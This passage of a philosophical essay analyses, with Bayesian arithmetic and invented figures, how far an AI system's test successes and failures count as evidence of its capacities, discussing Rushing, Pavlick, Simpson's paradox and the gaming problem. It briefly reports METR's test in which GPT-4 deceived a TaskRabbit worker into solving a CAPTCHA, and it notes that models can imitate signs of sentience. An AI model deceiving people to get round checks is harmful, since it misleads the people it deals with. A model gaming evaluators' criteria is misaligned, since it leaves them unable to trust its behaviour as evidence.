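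Dorst's *Rational Polarization* describes the exception that might help the critic most. In its example, a puzzle asks whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. If you find a word, you can be certain that the answer is yes, but if you find none, you should become only slightly less confident, because you may have missed one. Dorst argues that someone who does many such puzzles can rationally expect her average confidence to rise, because some of the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how to respond to it. A critic of AI could likewise say that we should expect our credence to fall, because failures are clear and successes ambiguous.

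This supports a weaker claim than the rule. On Dorst's account, reflection still holds whenever a person simply updates on the true answer to a question, such as whether the system passed. Even in the puzzles, the ambiguous result moves the credence a little in the opposite direction from the clear result. So if successes are the ambiguous results, they should still raise the credence somewhat.

### When a pass makes us doubt the test

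A better defence of the critics is that a surprising success can be a good reason to doubt the test. If a pocket calculator passed an exam in moral philosophy, most people would suspect that the exam was flawed. A tester can allow for this by assigning one credence to the test's validity and another to the AI's having the capacity, then updating both on the result.

Suppose she gives a system a 5% chance of having some capacity and the test an 80% chance of being valid, and regards the two as independent. If the test is valid, 90% of systems with the capacity pass it and only 2% of those without it do. If the test is invalid, 60% of systems pass whether or not they have the capacity. All these figures are invented. In 10,000 such cases, the results would on average be as follows:

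| | Cases | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity present, test valid | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Capacity present, test invalid | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Capacity absent, test valid | 7,600 | 152 | 7,448 |
| Capacity absent, test invalid | 1,900 | 1,140 | 760 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,712 | 8,288 |

Of the 1,712 passes, 512 are on a valid test, so a pass lowers the tester's credence that the test is valid from 80% to about 30%. The system has the capacity in 420 of the 1,712, so a pass also raises her credence that it has the capacity from 5% to about 25%. A failure lowers her credence in the capacity to about 1% and raises her credence that the test is valid to about 90%, because she expected the system to fail a valid test.

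A tester can therefore rationally trust a test, see a system pass it and then think that the test was probably bad. She still thinks that the system probably lacks the capacity, but her credence that it has the capacity has to rise above 5%. If v is the prior probability that the test is valid, a system with the capacity passes with probability 0.9v + 0.6(1 − v), and a system without it passes with probability 0.02v + 0.6(1 − v). The difference is 0.88v, which is zero only if v is zero, meaning that she considered the test worthless from the start. In that case, systems with and without the capacity are also equally likely to fail, so a failure wouldn't have been evidence either.

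Partial distrust of the test makes both a pass and a failure weaker evidence. If she had given the test only a 10% chance of being valid, a pass would have raised her credence in the capacity from 5% to 5.8%, and a failure would have lowered it to 4.1%. Under other assumptions, the test could be misleading, so that a pass lowers her credence and a failure raises it.

New information about the test can cancel all the support that a pass gave. If the tester learns that the system had seen the answers in training, and that this made the test invalid, her credence in the capacity returns to 5%. But if she learns that the test was valid, her credence must rise to about 70%, because the system has the capacity in 360 of the 512 passes on a valid test. Her current 25% is the average of these two figures, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Merely suspecting a fault doesn't entitle her to treat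 the test as invalid.

Marcus describes one such investigation, in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions by picking out words in a passage. They added a distracting sentence to each passage, such as one about a fictional quarterback in a different football game, and average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. This drop was a good reason to give the original scores less weight, just as they would have deserved more weight if accuracy had stayed at 75%.

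### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often complain that critics name something that only a thinking machine could do, then ask for something else when a machine does it. Gilestro writes that the criteria "shift whenever they are met". When GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, he says, the main criticism was that its success was no evidence of legal reasoning, not that it had done badly.

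In the worked example, the tester moves the goalposts too. She trusted the test at 80%, saw a pass and now trusts it at 30%, so it would be sensible for her to ask for a better one. The complaint is justified against someone who lowers their trust in a test after a pass but leaves their credence in the capacity unchanged, especially if they would have cited a failure on the same test as evidence. It is not justified against someone who never trusted the bar exam as a test of legal reasoning, as long as they also ignored the failures of earlier models. Critics also hold different views, so the person who proposed a test may not be the one who dismisses the result.

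Gilestro's historical example is much graver. Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston, wrote accomplished poetry in the 1760s and 1770s, and printers refused to believe it was hers. In 1772 eighteen prominent men questioned her about the poems and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson later called the poems "below the dignity of criticism". Gilestro stresses that the moral situations of Wheatley and a language model are not comparable, and is interested only in the form of the argument. Passing the examination did not change Jefferson's opinion of her ability, though failing it would surely have counted against her.

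Moving the goalposts becomes harder to justify each time it happens. Suppose a system passes three tests with the same invented rates as before, and any faults in the tests are independent. A critic whose credence in the capacity starts at 5% should raise it to about 25% after one pass, 67% after two and 93% after three. Her reasons for blaming the tests also get weaker. She starts with 80% trust in each test, and a pass lowers that to 30% for the first test and 61% for the second, but leaves it at 80% for the third because she is no longer surprised by a pass. If a single fault would make all three tests invalid, three passes raise her credence in the capacity to only 43%. A critic who suspects such a fault, for instance that all the answers were in the training data, therefore has a much better case than one who finds a new excuse each time.

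Enthusiasts move the goalposts as well, usually after a failure. If an enthusiast starts out 95% sure that a system has the capacity and, like the critic, 80% sure that the test is valid, her credence in the test's validity should drop to 59% when the system fails. She can fairly say that the test was probably worse than she had thought, but she should also lower her credence in the capacity to 78%.

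## The rule that behaviour counts only alongside a theoretical feature

A critic of behavioural testing can avoid the one-sided rule by treating successes and failures alike, so that neither is evidence about a capacity until we know something about how the system works. Rushing thinks this is what the critics really mean. He formulates the overattribution heuristic as the rule that an AI's test results are no evidence about its general cognitive abilities unless we have theoretical grounds for thinking that it has or lacks them.

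The heuristic is meant to correct people's tendency to read too much into behaviour. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. People formed attachments to it even though they knew it was a program. Animal researchers have a similar warning in Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic. According to *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), his owner was unconsciously giving him cues to the right answers. The same paper compares Hans to image-recognition networks, which sometimes name objects more accurately than people do but fail on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. If observers are this easily impressed, a rule against counting impressive behaviour at all can seem appealing.

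### The features the critics have in mind

Rushing finds the heuristic in three arguments, each of which appeals to a theoretical feature, A. For Bender and Koller, the feature is symbol grounding, the link between words and what they refer to. They take the idea from Stevan Harnad, who pointed out that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. They also cite findings that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen.

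On Rushing's reading, Bender, Gebru and colleagues relied on the same feature in 2021, when they called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model has no communicative intent, because its training "never included sharing thoughts with a listener", and that readers supply the meaning of its text themselves. Marcus held that the missing feature is a kind of symbolic representation with a hierarchical structure, like the tree diagrams that separate a sentence's main clause from its subordinate clauses. He argued that neural networks learn correlations between unstructured features, so they generalise badly to situations unlike those in their training.

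Rushing reads all three arguments the same way. The critics don't count fluent text or a high game score as evidence, because it would impress people whether or not the capacity was there. But they do count behaviour once they have taken the theoretical feature into account. Marcus, for instance, gives great weight to failures on transfer tests. Rushing attributes this to Marcus's prior belief that neural networks lack the representations such tests require.

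### Four conditions

Rushing turns the heuristic into four conditions on a person's credences:

1. P(H | E) = P(H). A success by itself leaves the credence in the capacity unchanged.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). If we know that the system has the feature, a success raises the credence. For example, if we know that an AI can compile and run Java programs, its correct answers about what a program outputs are evidence that it understands Java.
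3. P(H | ¬E, ¬A) < P(H | ¬A). If we know that the system lacks the feature, a failure lowers the credence. For example, a Go program without the right symbolic representations loses to a simple encircling strategy, so we become less confident that it understands Go.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). If we know that the system succeeded, learning that it has the feature raises the credence. For example, a system has tunnelled through the bricks in Breakout, and we then discover that it can bind variables, meaning that it can assign different values to the same symbol, as in algebra.

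By conservation of expected evidence, if a success leaves the credence unchanged, so does a failure, and P(H | ¬E) also equals P(H). If a failure by a system without the feature lowers the credence, a success by such a system must raise it. A critic who accepts the third condition must therefore give some weight to the successes of systems that lack the feature.

### Why a failure would support the feature

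Rushing's main result, his Proposition 1, is that anyone who accepts all four conditions must also accept the following:

P(A | ¬E) > P(A | E)

Under this rule, a failure makes it more likely that the system has the theoretical feature, and a success makes it less likely. Rushing considers this absurd, because we would have to become more confident that a trash can has symbol grounding when it fails to answer our questions, and less confident that an undergraduate has it when she answers them. People who think these features matter normally reason the other way. They regard coherent sentences as at least weak evidence of grounding, and they deny that rocks have symbolic representations partly because rocks do nothing sophisticated.

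Rushing proves the result by contradiction, but a shorter proof makes it easier to see why the result holds. It uses four letters, each standing for the probability that a system has the capacity given one combination of test result and whether the system has the feature.

| Probability of the capacity (H) | Feature present (A) | Feature absent (¬A) |
|---|---|---|
| Success (E) | α | β |
| Failure (¬E) | γ | λ |

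Let p be the probability that a system that passes has the feature, P(A | E), and let q be the same probability for a system that fails, P(A | ¬E). The overall probability of the capacity after each result is then a weighted average:

P(H | E) = pα + (1 − p)β

P(H | ¬E) = qγ + (1 − q)λ

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives:

P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E) = q(α − γ) + (1 − q)(β − λ) + (p − q)(α − β)

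The first condition makes the left side zero. The second makes α greater than γ, because P(H | A) is an average of the two and α is above it. By the same reasoning, the third condition makes β greater than λ, and the fourth makes α greater than β. The first two terms on the right therefore add up to a positive number, so the last term must be negative. Since α − β is positive, p − q is negative, so p is less than q.

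The first two terms give the difference that would remain if the feature were equally common among systems that pass and systems that fail. The capacity would then be more common among those that pass. This difference is cancelled only if the feature, which is associated with the capacity, is rarer among systems that pass.

An invented population of 300 systems illustrates this.

| | Systems | With the capacity | Share with the capacity |
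|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, feature present | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Pass, feature absent | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Fail, feature present | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Fail, feature absent | 30 | 3 | 10% |

Of the 180 systems that pass, 72 have the capacity, as do 48 of the 120 that fail. Both shares are 40%, so learning only whether a system passed leaves the probability that it has the capacity at 40%. The other conditions hold too. A pass raises the probability from 62% to 80% among systems with the feature, and a failure lowers it from 18% to 10% among those without it. If a tester already knows that a system passed, learning that it has the feature raises the probability from 40% to 80%.

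Half of the 300 systems have the feature, but 90 of the 120 that fail have it. A failure therefore raises the probability that a system has the feature from 50% to 75%, while a pass lowers it to 33%. The three terms in the identity are 0.225, 0.025 and −0.25, which add up to zero.

### Simpson's paradox and the direction of causes

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, in which dividing a population into groups makes an association between two things appear, disappear or reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with figures on a medical treatment for 52 patients, taken from Simpson's 1951 paper.

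| | Recovered with treatment | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8 of 13 (about 61%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Treated patients recover more often than untreated patients among both men and women, but not in the group as a whole. This is because men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and a smaller share of men get it.

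Simpson's figures satisfy all four of Rushing's conditions if treatment stands for passing, recovery for having the capacity, and being a man for having the feature. They also have the consequence he derives, since a randomly chosen patient has a 38% chance of being a man, but an untreated patient has a 58% chance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a theorem that explains much of Proposition 1. An association that holds in both groups can't vanish in the whole population unless group membership is correlated with the treatment. So anyone who accepts the first three conditions must think the feature and success on the test are correlated. The fourth condition makes the correlation negative.

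Nobody finds it absurd that the untreated patients were mostly men, since there could be many reasons for that, none of which requires that being a man makes treatment less likely in general. Rushing's result seems absurd only because it conflicts with what we believe about the feature's effects, and he explains the conflict with two causal diagrams.

In a collider, two independent causes have a common effect. The two coins and the bell described earlier are an example, because the coins are independent until one learns whether the bell rang. The heuristic treats success and the capacity like the two coins, and the feature like the bell:

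E → A ← H

But people who think the feature matters believe that it helps to produce the capacity, which in turn helps to produce the behaviour. That is a chain:

A → H → E

In a chain like this one, behaviour is normally evidence about both earlier links. Rushing objects that the critics' credences fit a collider even though their causal beliefs form a chain. He does not accuse them of thinking that passing a test causes a system to have symbol grounding.

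Another plausible arrangement is that the feature helps to produce the capacity but also makes success less likely in some other way. For example, a mixed group of six-year-olds and chatbots might be asked to write a page about the history of Portugal within a minute. The children's words have a link to the world, while a critic would say that the chatbots' words don't. But nearly all the children fail, and nearly all the chatbots pass. If we know only that a member of this group failed, we should become more confident that its words have a link to the world.

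Opposing effects of this kind also occur in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Hesslow's example of birth control pills, which promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent them by preventing pregnancy, which can also cause clots. If these effects happened to balance, the pills would have no overall association with clots.

So Proposition 1 has a sensible interpretation for tests on which systems with the feature do worse. The heuristic still fails as a general rule, because it is supposed to hold for every test, including those on which grounding should help, such as advising someone on how to build a catapult. There is also no reason to expect the opposing effects to cancel exactly in test after test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman suggesting that associations reverse in at most about 3% of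 randomly generated tables, although real data need not resemble random tables.

The trash can example also makes the problem look larger than it is. Suppose someone gives a trash can a generous 1% chance of having symbol grounding and is 99.9% sure that it will not answer a question. Its silence can then raise the 1% to at most 1.001%, because an almost certain result can hardly change any credence. A stranger implication of the heuristic is that if the trash can did answer, we would have to become less confident that it has symbol grounding.

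### Ways out

A defender could keep the condition that success and capacity are independent but give up one of the others. Rushing argues that each choice leads to a new absurdity.

The defender could deny that success raises the credence when the feature is present. But if success lowers it, then hearing a person with symbol grounding speak coherently should make us less confident that she understands the language. The defender might prefer to say that success makes no difference in such cases, so that α equals γ. But β is still greater than λ, so p must still be less than q, and failure still supports the feature.

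We do no better by denying that failure lowers our credence when the feature is absent. If failure raises it, then a table's failure to answer our questions should make us more confident that the table understands language, even though we know it has no symbol grounding.

Here too a defender might say that failure makes no difference, and this time there is a serious reason for saying so. Bender and Koller write that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". If grounding is strictly necessary for understanding, a system without it has no chance of understanding, whatever it does. Then β and λ are both zero, and the third condition fails because a credence of zero can't go any lower. The result survives anyway. The two weighted averages are now pα and qγ, and independence makes them equal, so:

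p = qγ/α

Since γ is less than α, p is still less than q. With the values of α, γ and q from the 300 systems, q is 75% and p would be about 47%. So even a critic who adopts the strongest possible theory about the feature has to treat failure as evidence for it.

The last possibility is to deny that finding the feature in a successful system raises the credence in its capacity. This reverses the result if β is greater than α, because p must then be greater than q, and success supports the feature, as critics would want. But then a successful system is more likely to understand if it lacks the feature that is supposed to be crucial to understanding. Rushing compares this to learning that a human player was hidden inside the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine, and concluding that the machinery itself knew something about chess. A defender can't avoid this by saying that the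 feature makes no difference to successful systems. If α equals β, the last term of the identity is zero and the other two are positive, so success and capacity can't be independent.

Rushing concludes that the independence condition has to go, and that without it nothing is left of the heuristic. (He also considers a weaker rule, on which behaviour counts for very little.)

There is another way out that he doesn't discuss. His conditions assume that the critic is unsure whether the system has the feature. But a critic who knows that a model has learned only from text may be certain that it lacks grounding. The conditions about systems with the feature then describe a case to which she gives zero probability, so the argument for Proposition 1 can't start. She can consistently hold that success and capacity are independent.

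If she is certain that the feature is absent, the rule makes failures as uninformative as successes, because P(H | E) is then β, P(H | ¬E) is λ, and independence makes them equal. To count a chatbot's mistakes as evidence, she must also count its successes. Among the 150 imaginary systems without the feature, a failure lowers the probability of the capacity from 18% to 10%, and a success raises it to 20%.

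### Whether the critics hold this view

Rushing's argument defeats the four conditions taken together, but the critics probably don't accept the first. He quotes Bender and Koller's warning that researchers must be "extra careful in devising evaluations for machine understanding". Someone who thought behaviour was no evidence would have no reason to devise evaluations. Bender and Koller also recommend creating more demanding tasks and testing models on several of them, since a system that captures meaning should do well on more than one.

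Bender and Koller also examine why models succeed. For example, BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well at a task about the reasoning behind arguments. Niven and Kao found that its accuracy fell to chance when they added altered examples that made certain giveaway words useless as clues. McCoy and colleagues found that BERT judged whether one sentence followed from another by how much their words and phrases overlapped. It did significantly worse than chance on examples designed to defeat that shortcut. Bender and Koller use these studies to explain away high scores, which would be unnecessary if high scores had never been evidence.

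Rushing's four conditions all concern the same test, so, as with the one-sided rule, the critics can also be consistent by giving different weights to different tests. Bender and Koller give little weight to the octopus's small talk and a lot to its inability to help with the bear. Rushing recognises that Marcus makes an exception for transfer tests, but thinks these count for Marcus only because of what he already believes about neural networks. Even if that is right, those beliefs explain why Marcus expects transfer tests to be informative, but they don't make the results independent of whether a system has the capacity.

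Grzankowski and colleagues offer a more useful classification of the critics' arguments. In what they call the robustness strategy, a critic finds a task on which a system fails although it should succeed if it had the capacity, and lowers their credence accordingly. This treats behaviour as evidence from the start. The etiological strategy appeals instead to how a system came to behave as it does, and it has two versions:

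- In a superfluity argument, the critic holds that the system's training or mechanism already explains the behaviour, so that we don't need the capacity to explain it. In terms of error rates, the guess rate for that behaviour is close to 1 − s.
- In an exclusion argument, the critic holds that a system with the wrong history can't have the capacity at all. This is the case in which β and λ are zero. Grzankowski and colleagues place the stochastic parrots argument here.

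Both versions allow that some behaviour is informative. A superfluity argument applies only to behaviour that the training would probably produce even without the capacity, and an exclusion argument depends on a theory about what the capacity requires. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that anyone can be confident of such theories while cognitive science is so young. They add that a model might learn to represent people's intentions from predicting text, or from human ratings of its answers, even if nobody shared thoughts with it.

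None of the critics whom Rushing names seems to have published a reply. PhilSci Archive, an online repository for the philosophy of science, still listed his paper as a preprint in October 2025. But some recent critiques come close to explicitly endorsing the heuristic. One is *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026), which criticises a language model called Centaur. Centaur's developers trained it on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychology experiments, and they consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because it predicts human choices so well.

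Da Pelo and colleagues reply that "fit-to-behaviour alone is not evidence" that Centaur has the same competence as people. They argue that many different mechanisms could produce the same choices, and that Centaur's training specifically rewarded it for matching human choices. They also tested five other language models on a standard decision task, giving them information about the task instead of Centaur's special training. Some matched human choices about as closely as Centaur did, which is good evidence that a close match doesn't require Centaur's training. But it is evidence that a close match is possible without humanlike competence only if we already have reason to think that the other models lack that competence.

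Their own method gives behaviour some weight. They score a model's "cognitive plausibility" by giving half the weight to whether it has the mechanisms that theories of cognition call for, a quarter to the range of tasks it covers, and a quarter to how closely its performance matches people's. A model with none of the mechanisms can therefore improve its score by behaving more like a person. This fits poorly with the claim that behaviour alone is no evidence, although a plausibility score is not a credence.

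We often don't know how much weight to give a result until we understand the system, and a defender of the rule might say that this is what "no evidence" means. But not knowing the weight is different from knowing that it is zero. A tester who thinks a pass may be strong evidence, weak evidence or none at all should usually give it some weight between strong and none. Its average weight would be exactly zero only if she also thought that a pass might count against the capacity, and that the possibilities for and against exactly balanced.

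### Weighing behaviour by its likely causes

Rushing accepts that people see minds too readily, and his alternative is meant to deal with the same bias. He proposes that testers consider the different ways in which a system might have produced the behaviour, and how plausible each of them is. If M₁, M₂ and so on are rival causal models, one of which must be correct, the law of total probability gives:

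P(H) = P(H | M₁) × P(M₁) + P(H | M₂) × P(M₂) + …

A test result can change both the credence in each model and the credence in the capacity according to that model.

Investigators found that Clever Hans, for example, usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that an observer gives 10% credence to the model that Hans does arithmetic and 90% to the model that he responds to cues. If the questioner knows the answer, both models predict success 90% of the time, so neither a right nor a wrong answer changes the observer's credences. If the questioner doesn't know the answer, the arithmetic model still predicts success 90% of the time, but the cue model predicts it only 5% of the time. A failure then lowers the credence that Hans can do arithmetic to about 1%, whereas a success would have raised it to 67%.

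On this approach, as under the heuristic, a result can provide no evidence. But the observer concludes this about one particular test, for a reason she can state. The same reasoning applies to failures as much as successes, and it suggests how to design a better test.

Safety testers face similar questions about cues. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined whether GPT-4 could get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and reported that GPT-4 had deceived the worker. Melanie Mitchell, one of the critics in the alphabet dispute, objected that the testers had heavily prompted and guided GPT-4. If a model with no ability to plan a deception would have produced the same deceptive message from those prompts, the message is weak evidence of that ability. Testers can check this by repeating the experiment with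 less help.

Rushing also recommends that researchers revise their causal models when a system behaves in a way the models made unlikely. Behaviour can then count even for a critic who is certain that the feature is absent, as long as she isn't certain that the capacity requires it. Suppose, using invented figures, that she knows a chatbot has no symbol grounding, and she is 80% confident that understanding requires grounding. If it does, the chatbot has no understanding and only a 2% chance of passing a demanding test. If it doesn't, the chatbot has a 40% chance of passing, and she would be 90% confident that it understands if it passed and 20% confident if it failed.

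| | Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence that understanding requires grounding | 80% | 17% | 87% |
| Credence that the chatbot understands | 10% | 75% | 3% |

She counts both passes and failures as evidence, and never has to treat a failure as a sign of grounding. A pass changes her opinion more than a failure does because her theory made a pass so unlikely.

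People using this approach still have to estimate the probabilities themselves. Someone who is too ready to see minds in machines may also overestimate how hard a task is without the capacity, and so give a success too much weight. But she has to say what she thinks would happen if the capacity were missing, and others can test that with an experiment, as Niven and Kao did with BERT.

Mitchell also wants AI researchers to work with cognitive scientists on better tests. Rushing agrees, but thinks Mitchell trusts existing theories of cognition too much. Judging one test better than another requires a theory of what produces the behaviour, and that theory may be wrong. For example, researchers might design a test on the assumption that reasoning requires variable binding, and later discover that an intelligent system can reason without it, or even that people do.

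## The rule that behaviour counts for very little

A critic who gives up the claim that behaviour is no evidence can fall back on the claim that it is weak evidence. On this weakened rule, which Rushing also examines, a success raises the credence in a capacity by only a tiny amount, ε, unless we know whether the system has the relevant theoretical feature:

P(H | E) − P(H) = ε, where ε is above zero but close to it

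The other three conditions of the overattribution heuristic are unchanged. Rushing's example is a language model that writes a poem about a peanut butter sandwich stuck in a video recorder. The poem is evidence that the model understands what a peanut butter sandwich is, but so slight that we could ignore it for most practical purposes.

### Pavlick's higher bar

Rushing finds a version of this rule in the work of the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), she argues that until we can describe the mechanisms inside language models, their "successes or failures tell us little" about whether they can serve as models of human language. She admits this is a higher bar than we set for people, whose brains we can't inspect so closely. But she thinks anyone who proposes a program as a model of the human mind should know how the program works.

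Pavlick applies the same caution to failures. Most of her paper defends language models against critics who cite mistakes in logic as evidence that neural networks lack symbols, meaning separate, reusable parts that combine according to rules. She replies with experiments on the networks' internal representations. In one, her group trained networks to label drawings with made-up words such as "dax". Each word stood for a combination of shape, layout and type of line, but the researchers never labelled these components separately during training. The networks still came to represent a circle the same way under different labels. The researchers could also remove a network's representation of the shape without disturbing what it had learned about the layout.

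Her question is narrower than whether a model has a capacity. A pocket calculator can multiply, but it doesn't multiply the way people do, so its correct answers are much better evidence of the capacity than of a humanlike method. Rushing recognises that her interest differs slightly from Bender's or Marcus's, but considers her advice the same in spirit.

### How a small ε limits what failure can show

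If a success adds only ε to the credence, the effect of a failure depends on how likely the failure was. Conservation of expected evidence gives:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | ¬E) × P(¬E)

Subtracting each side from P(H | E), and replacing 1 − P(E) with P(¬E), gives:

P(H | E) − P(H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E)] × P(¬E)

The left side is ε, so dividing by P(¬E) gives the gap between the two possible later credences:

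P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E) = ε / P(¬E)

The table shows the gap for a tester who starts at 50% and whose credence would rise by one percentage point after a success. The figures are invented.

| Probability of failure | Credence after success | Credence after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 49% | 2 points |
| 10% | 51% | 41% | 10 points |
| 2% | 51% | 1% | 50 points |

Someone who thinks that successes and failures both show little, as Pavlick does, belongs near the top of the table. A critic who is unimpressed by success but takes failure very seriously belongs in the bottom row.

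### Rushing's dilemma

Rushing's second result, Proposition 2, concerns people who accept the weakened rule and also believe, sensibly, that success makes the theoretical feature more likely. Let δ be the gap between the two later credences. Then at least one of the following must hold:

- among systems with the feature, the gap between success and failure is smaller than δ (α − γ < δ)
- among systems without the feature, the gap is smaller than δ (β − λ < δ)

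The identity behind Proposition 1 gives a quick proof:

δ = q(α − γ) + (1 − q)(β − λ) + (p − q)(α − β)

If success favours the feature, p is greater than q and the last term is positive. The first two terms must then add up to less than δ. They are a weighted average of the two gaps, so at least one gap must be less than δ.

Rushing uses this to pose a dilemma. If ε / P(¬E) is tiny, then δ is tiny too, and success and capacity are almost independent. He thinks that in most such cases we get the absurd result that failure supports the feature again, because otherwise behaviour would have to count for little even when we know about the feature. If the ratio isn't tiny, P(¬E) must be close to ε, and therefore close to zero. That would mean answering questions, writing poems and solving mathematical problems are common behaviours, which Rushing also finds implausible.

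### If the feature is rare

Proposition 2 requires only one of the two gaps to be small, and it can be the gap among systems without the feature, where the critics would expect behaviour to show little. In an imaginary population of a million systems, half pass a test. The feature is present in 1.2% of those that pass (p = 0.012) and 1% of those that fail (q = 0.01).

| | Systems | With the capacity | Share with the capacity |
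|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, feature present | 6,000 | 5,400 | 90% (α) |
| Pass, feature absent | 494,000 | 988 | 0.2% (β) |
| Fail, feature present | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% (γ) |
| Fail, feature absent | 495,000 | 495 | 0.1% (λ) |

Before the test, a randomly chosen system has a 0.89% chance of having the capacity. A pass raises this to only 1.28%, and a failure lowers it to 0.50%. But if we already know that the system has the feature, a pass raises the chance from 67% to 90%. Learning that a system that passed has the feature raises the chance from 1.28% to 90%. All the conditions of the weakened rule hold, yet a pass still makes the feature slightly more likely.

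So a sceptic who thinks the feature is rare can accept the weakened rule without treating failure as a sign of the feature. This reply follows arithmetically from Rushing's own conditions, though nobody seems to have published it. It also fits the beliefs he attributes to the critics, who he says regard the special features as rare in the world and therefore as hallmarks of true cognitive ability.

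The identity shows how far the reply extends, since success favours the feature whenever δ is greater than q(α − γ) + (1 − q)(β − λ). In the example, δ is about 0.78 points and this sum is about 0.60. Both terms of the sum are small, the first because the feature is rare and the second because systems without it almost never have the capacity. If 30% of the failing systems had the feature and the four shares stayed the same, δ would have to exceed 15 points, which is much more than very little evidence.

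The first half of the dilemma is therefore a bigger problem for someone undecided about the feature than for a firm sceptic. Pavlick says the debate is still "anybody's game". Suppose she gave a failing system a 50% chance of having the feature and used the four shares from the earlier example of 300 systems (80%, 20%, 50% and 10%). She would need a gap of more than 20 points for success to favour the feature. With a gap of one point, a successful system would have only an 18% chance of having it.

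Pavlick can avoid this problem by rejecting the conditions, because they don't suit her question. She points out that whether people accept an inference depends on its content as well as its logical form. If a model makes the same kind of mistake, its failure may be evidence that it works as people do. Until we know the mechanism, we may not know whether a given error is evidence that the model is more like us or less, and the two possibilities can roughly cancel out.

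The sceptic's reply also has a limit, because Rushing measures evidence in percentage points, and almost any result looks weak by that measure when the starting credence is close to zero. In the imaginary million, a pass multiplies the odds on the capacity by 1.44. If a system passed ten such tests, and the results were conditionally independent given whether it has the capacity, the credence would rise from 0.89% to about 26%. A sceptic who added only a fraction of a percentage point for each pass would soon have a credence that was far too low.

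### If nearly every system passes

The other half of the dilemma depends on which systems we have in mind. Fluent answers are rare if we count every object in the world, including trash cans, but they are common among language models trained on human text, whatever produces them. A tester can therefore reasonably be 98% sure that a new chatbot will write a passable poem.

The bottom row of the earlier table describes this tester. She starts with 50% credence in the capacity, gives failure only a 2% chance, and would move to 51% after a success or 1% after a failure. Her position is a coherent form of the view that successes are weak evidence and failures are strong evidence, a view that Ullman defends with an example about multiplication.

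But this view requires an extremely low slip rate. Suppose there are 10,000 such systems, of which 5,000 have the capacity, and 200 of the 10,000 fail. Since the credence after a failure is 1%, only two of the 200 can have the capacity. The slip rate is therefore two in 5,000, or 0.04%. The other 198 failures come from the 5,000 systems without the capacity, so the guess rate is about 96%.

The next table keeps the guess rate at 96% and changes only the slip rate. The tester again starts at 50%.

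| Slip rate | Credence after success | Credence after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 51% | 1% |
| 1% | 51% | 20% |
| 2% | 51% | 33% |
| 4% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 48% | 71% |

A slip rate of 2% would be excellent on most tests, but here it already makes a failure much weaker evidence against the capacity. At 10%, the test is misleading, because a failure counts in favour of the capacity. A critic who says that almost any chatbot would pass without understanding can treat a failure as decisive only if a chatbot that did understand would practically never fail.

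Some failures may be strong evidence that a capacity is missing, since a person who can add, for example, will almost always get two plus two right. But Grzankowski and colleagues collect several failures that are poor evidence of this. Asked how many r's there are in "strawberry", language models have often given the wrong number. They receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters, so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Models also gave the stock answer to an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on her own son, saying that the surgeon was the boy's mother even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother was already dead.

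The second failure looks worse, but people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it should be Noah. They know the story and can reason about it, but the familiar wording prompts an answer before they check the details.

### The gaming problem

Training on human text raises the guess rate because the text contains many examples of the behaviour that testers look for. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem in an essay on York University's news site, YFile (2023). The essay is about sentience, the capacity to feel, and starts with LaMDA, a Google language model. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked a conversation in which LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. From a person, these words would be evidence of feeling. But LaMDA's training text was full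 of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, so a model with no feelings could have produced the same words without any intention to deceive.

The same thing can happen without language. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient to teach doctors how hard to press during an examination. It senses pressure and responds with a pained expression that its designers copied from people. The expression shows only that they copied it, though a visitor who knew nothing about the project might be horrified.

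Behaviour counts for more in animals because they have not learned from records of human behaviour. Scientists look for signs of pain in crabs and octopuses, such as tending a wound or avoiding a place where they were harmed. No single sign is conclusive, so they look for many. Birch (2024), in *Testing for Sentience in AI*, explains that this strategy assumes the whole set of signs is much more likely if the animal is sentient than if it isn't. A system that has information about our criteria undermines this assumption, because it could produce the whole set by imitation.

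The number of signs then means little, as with the ten failures that had a common cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of ten signs is twice as likely if the system is sentient as if it isn't. Finding all ten raises a 10% credence in sentience to 99% if the signs are conditionally independent, but only to 18% if they always appear together.

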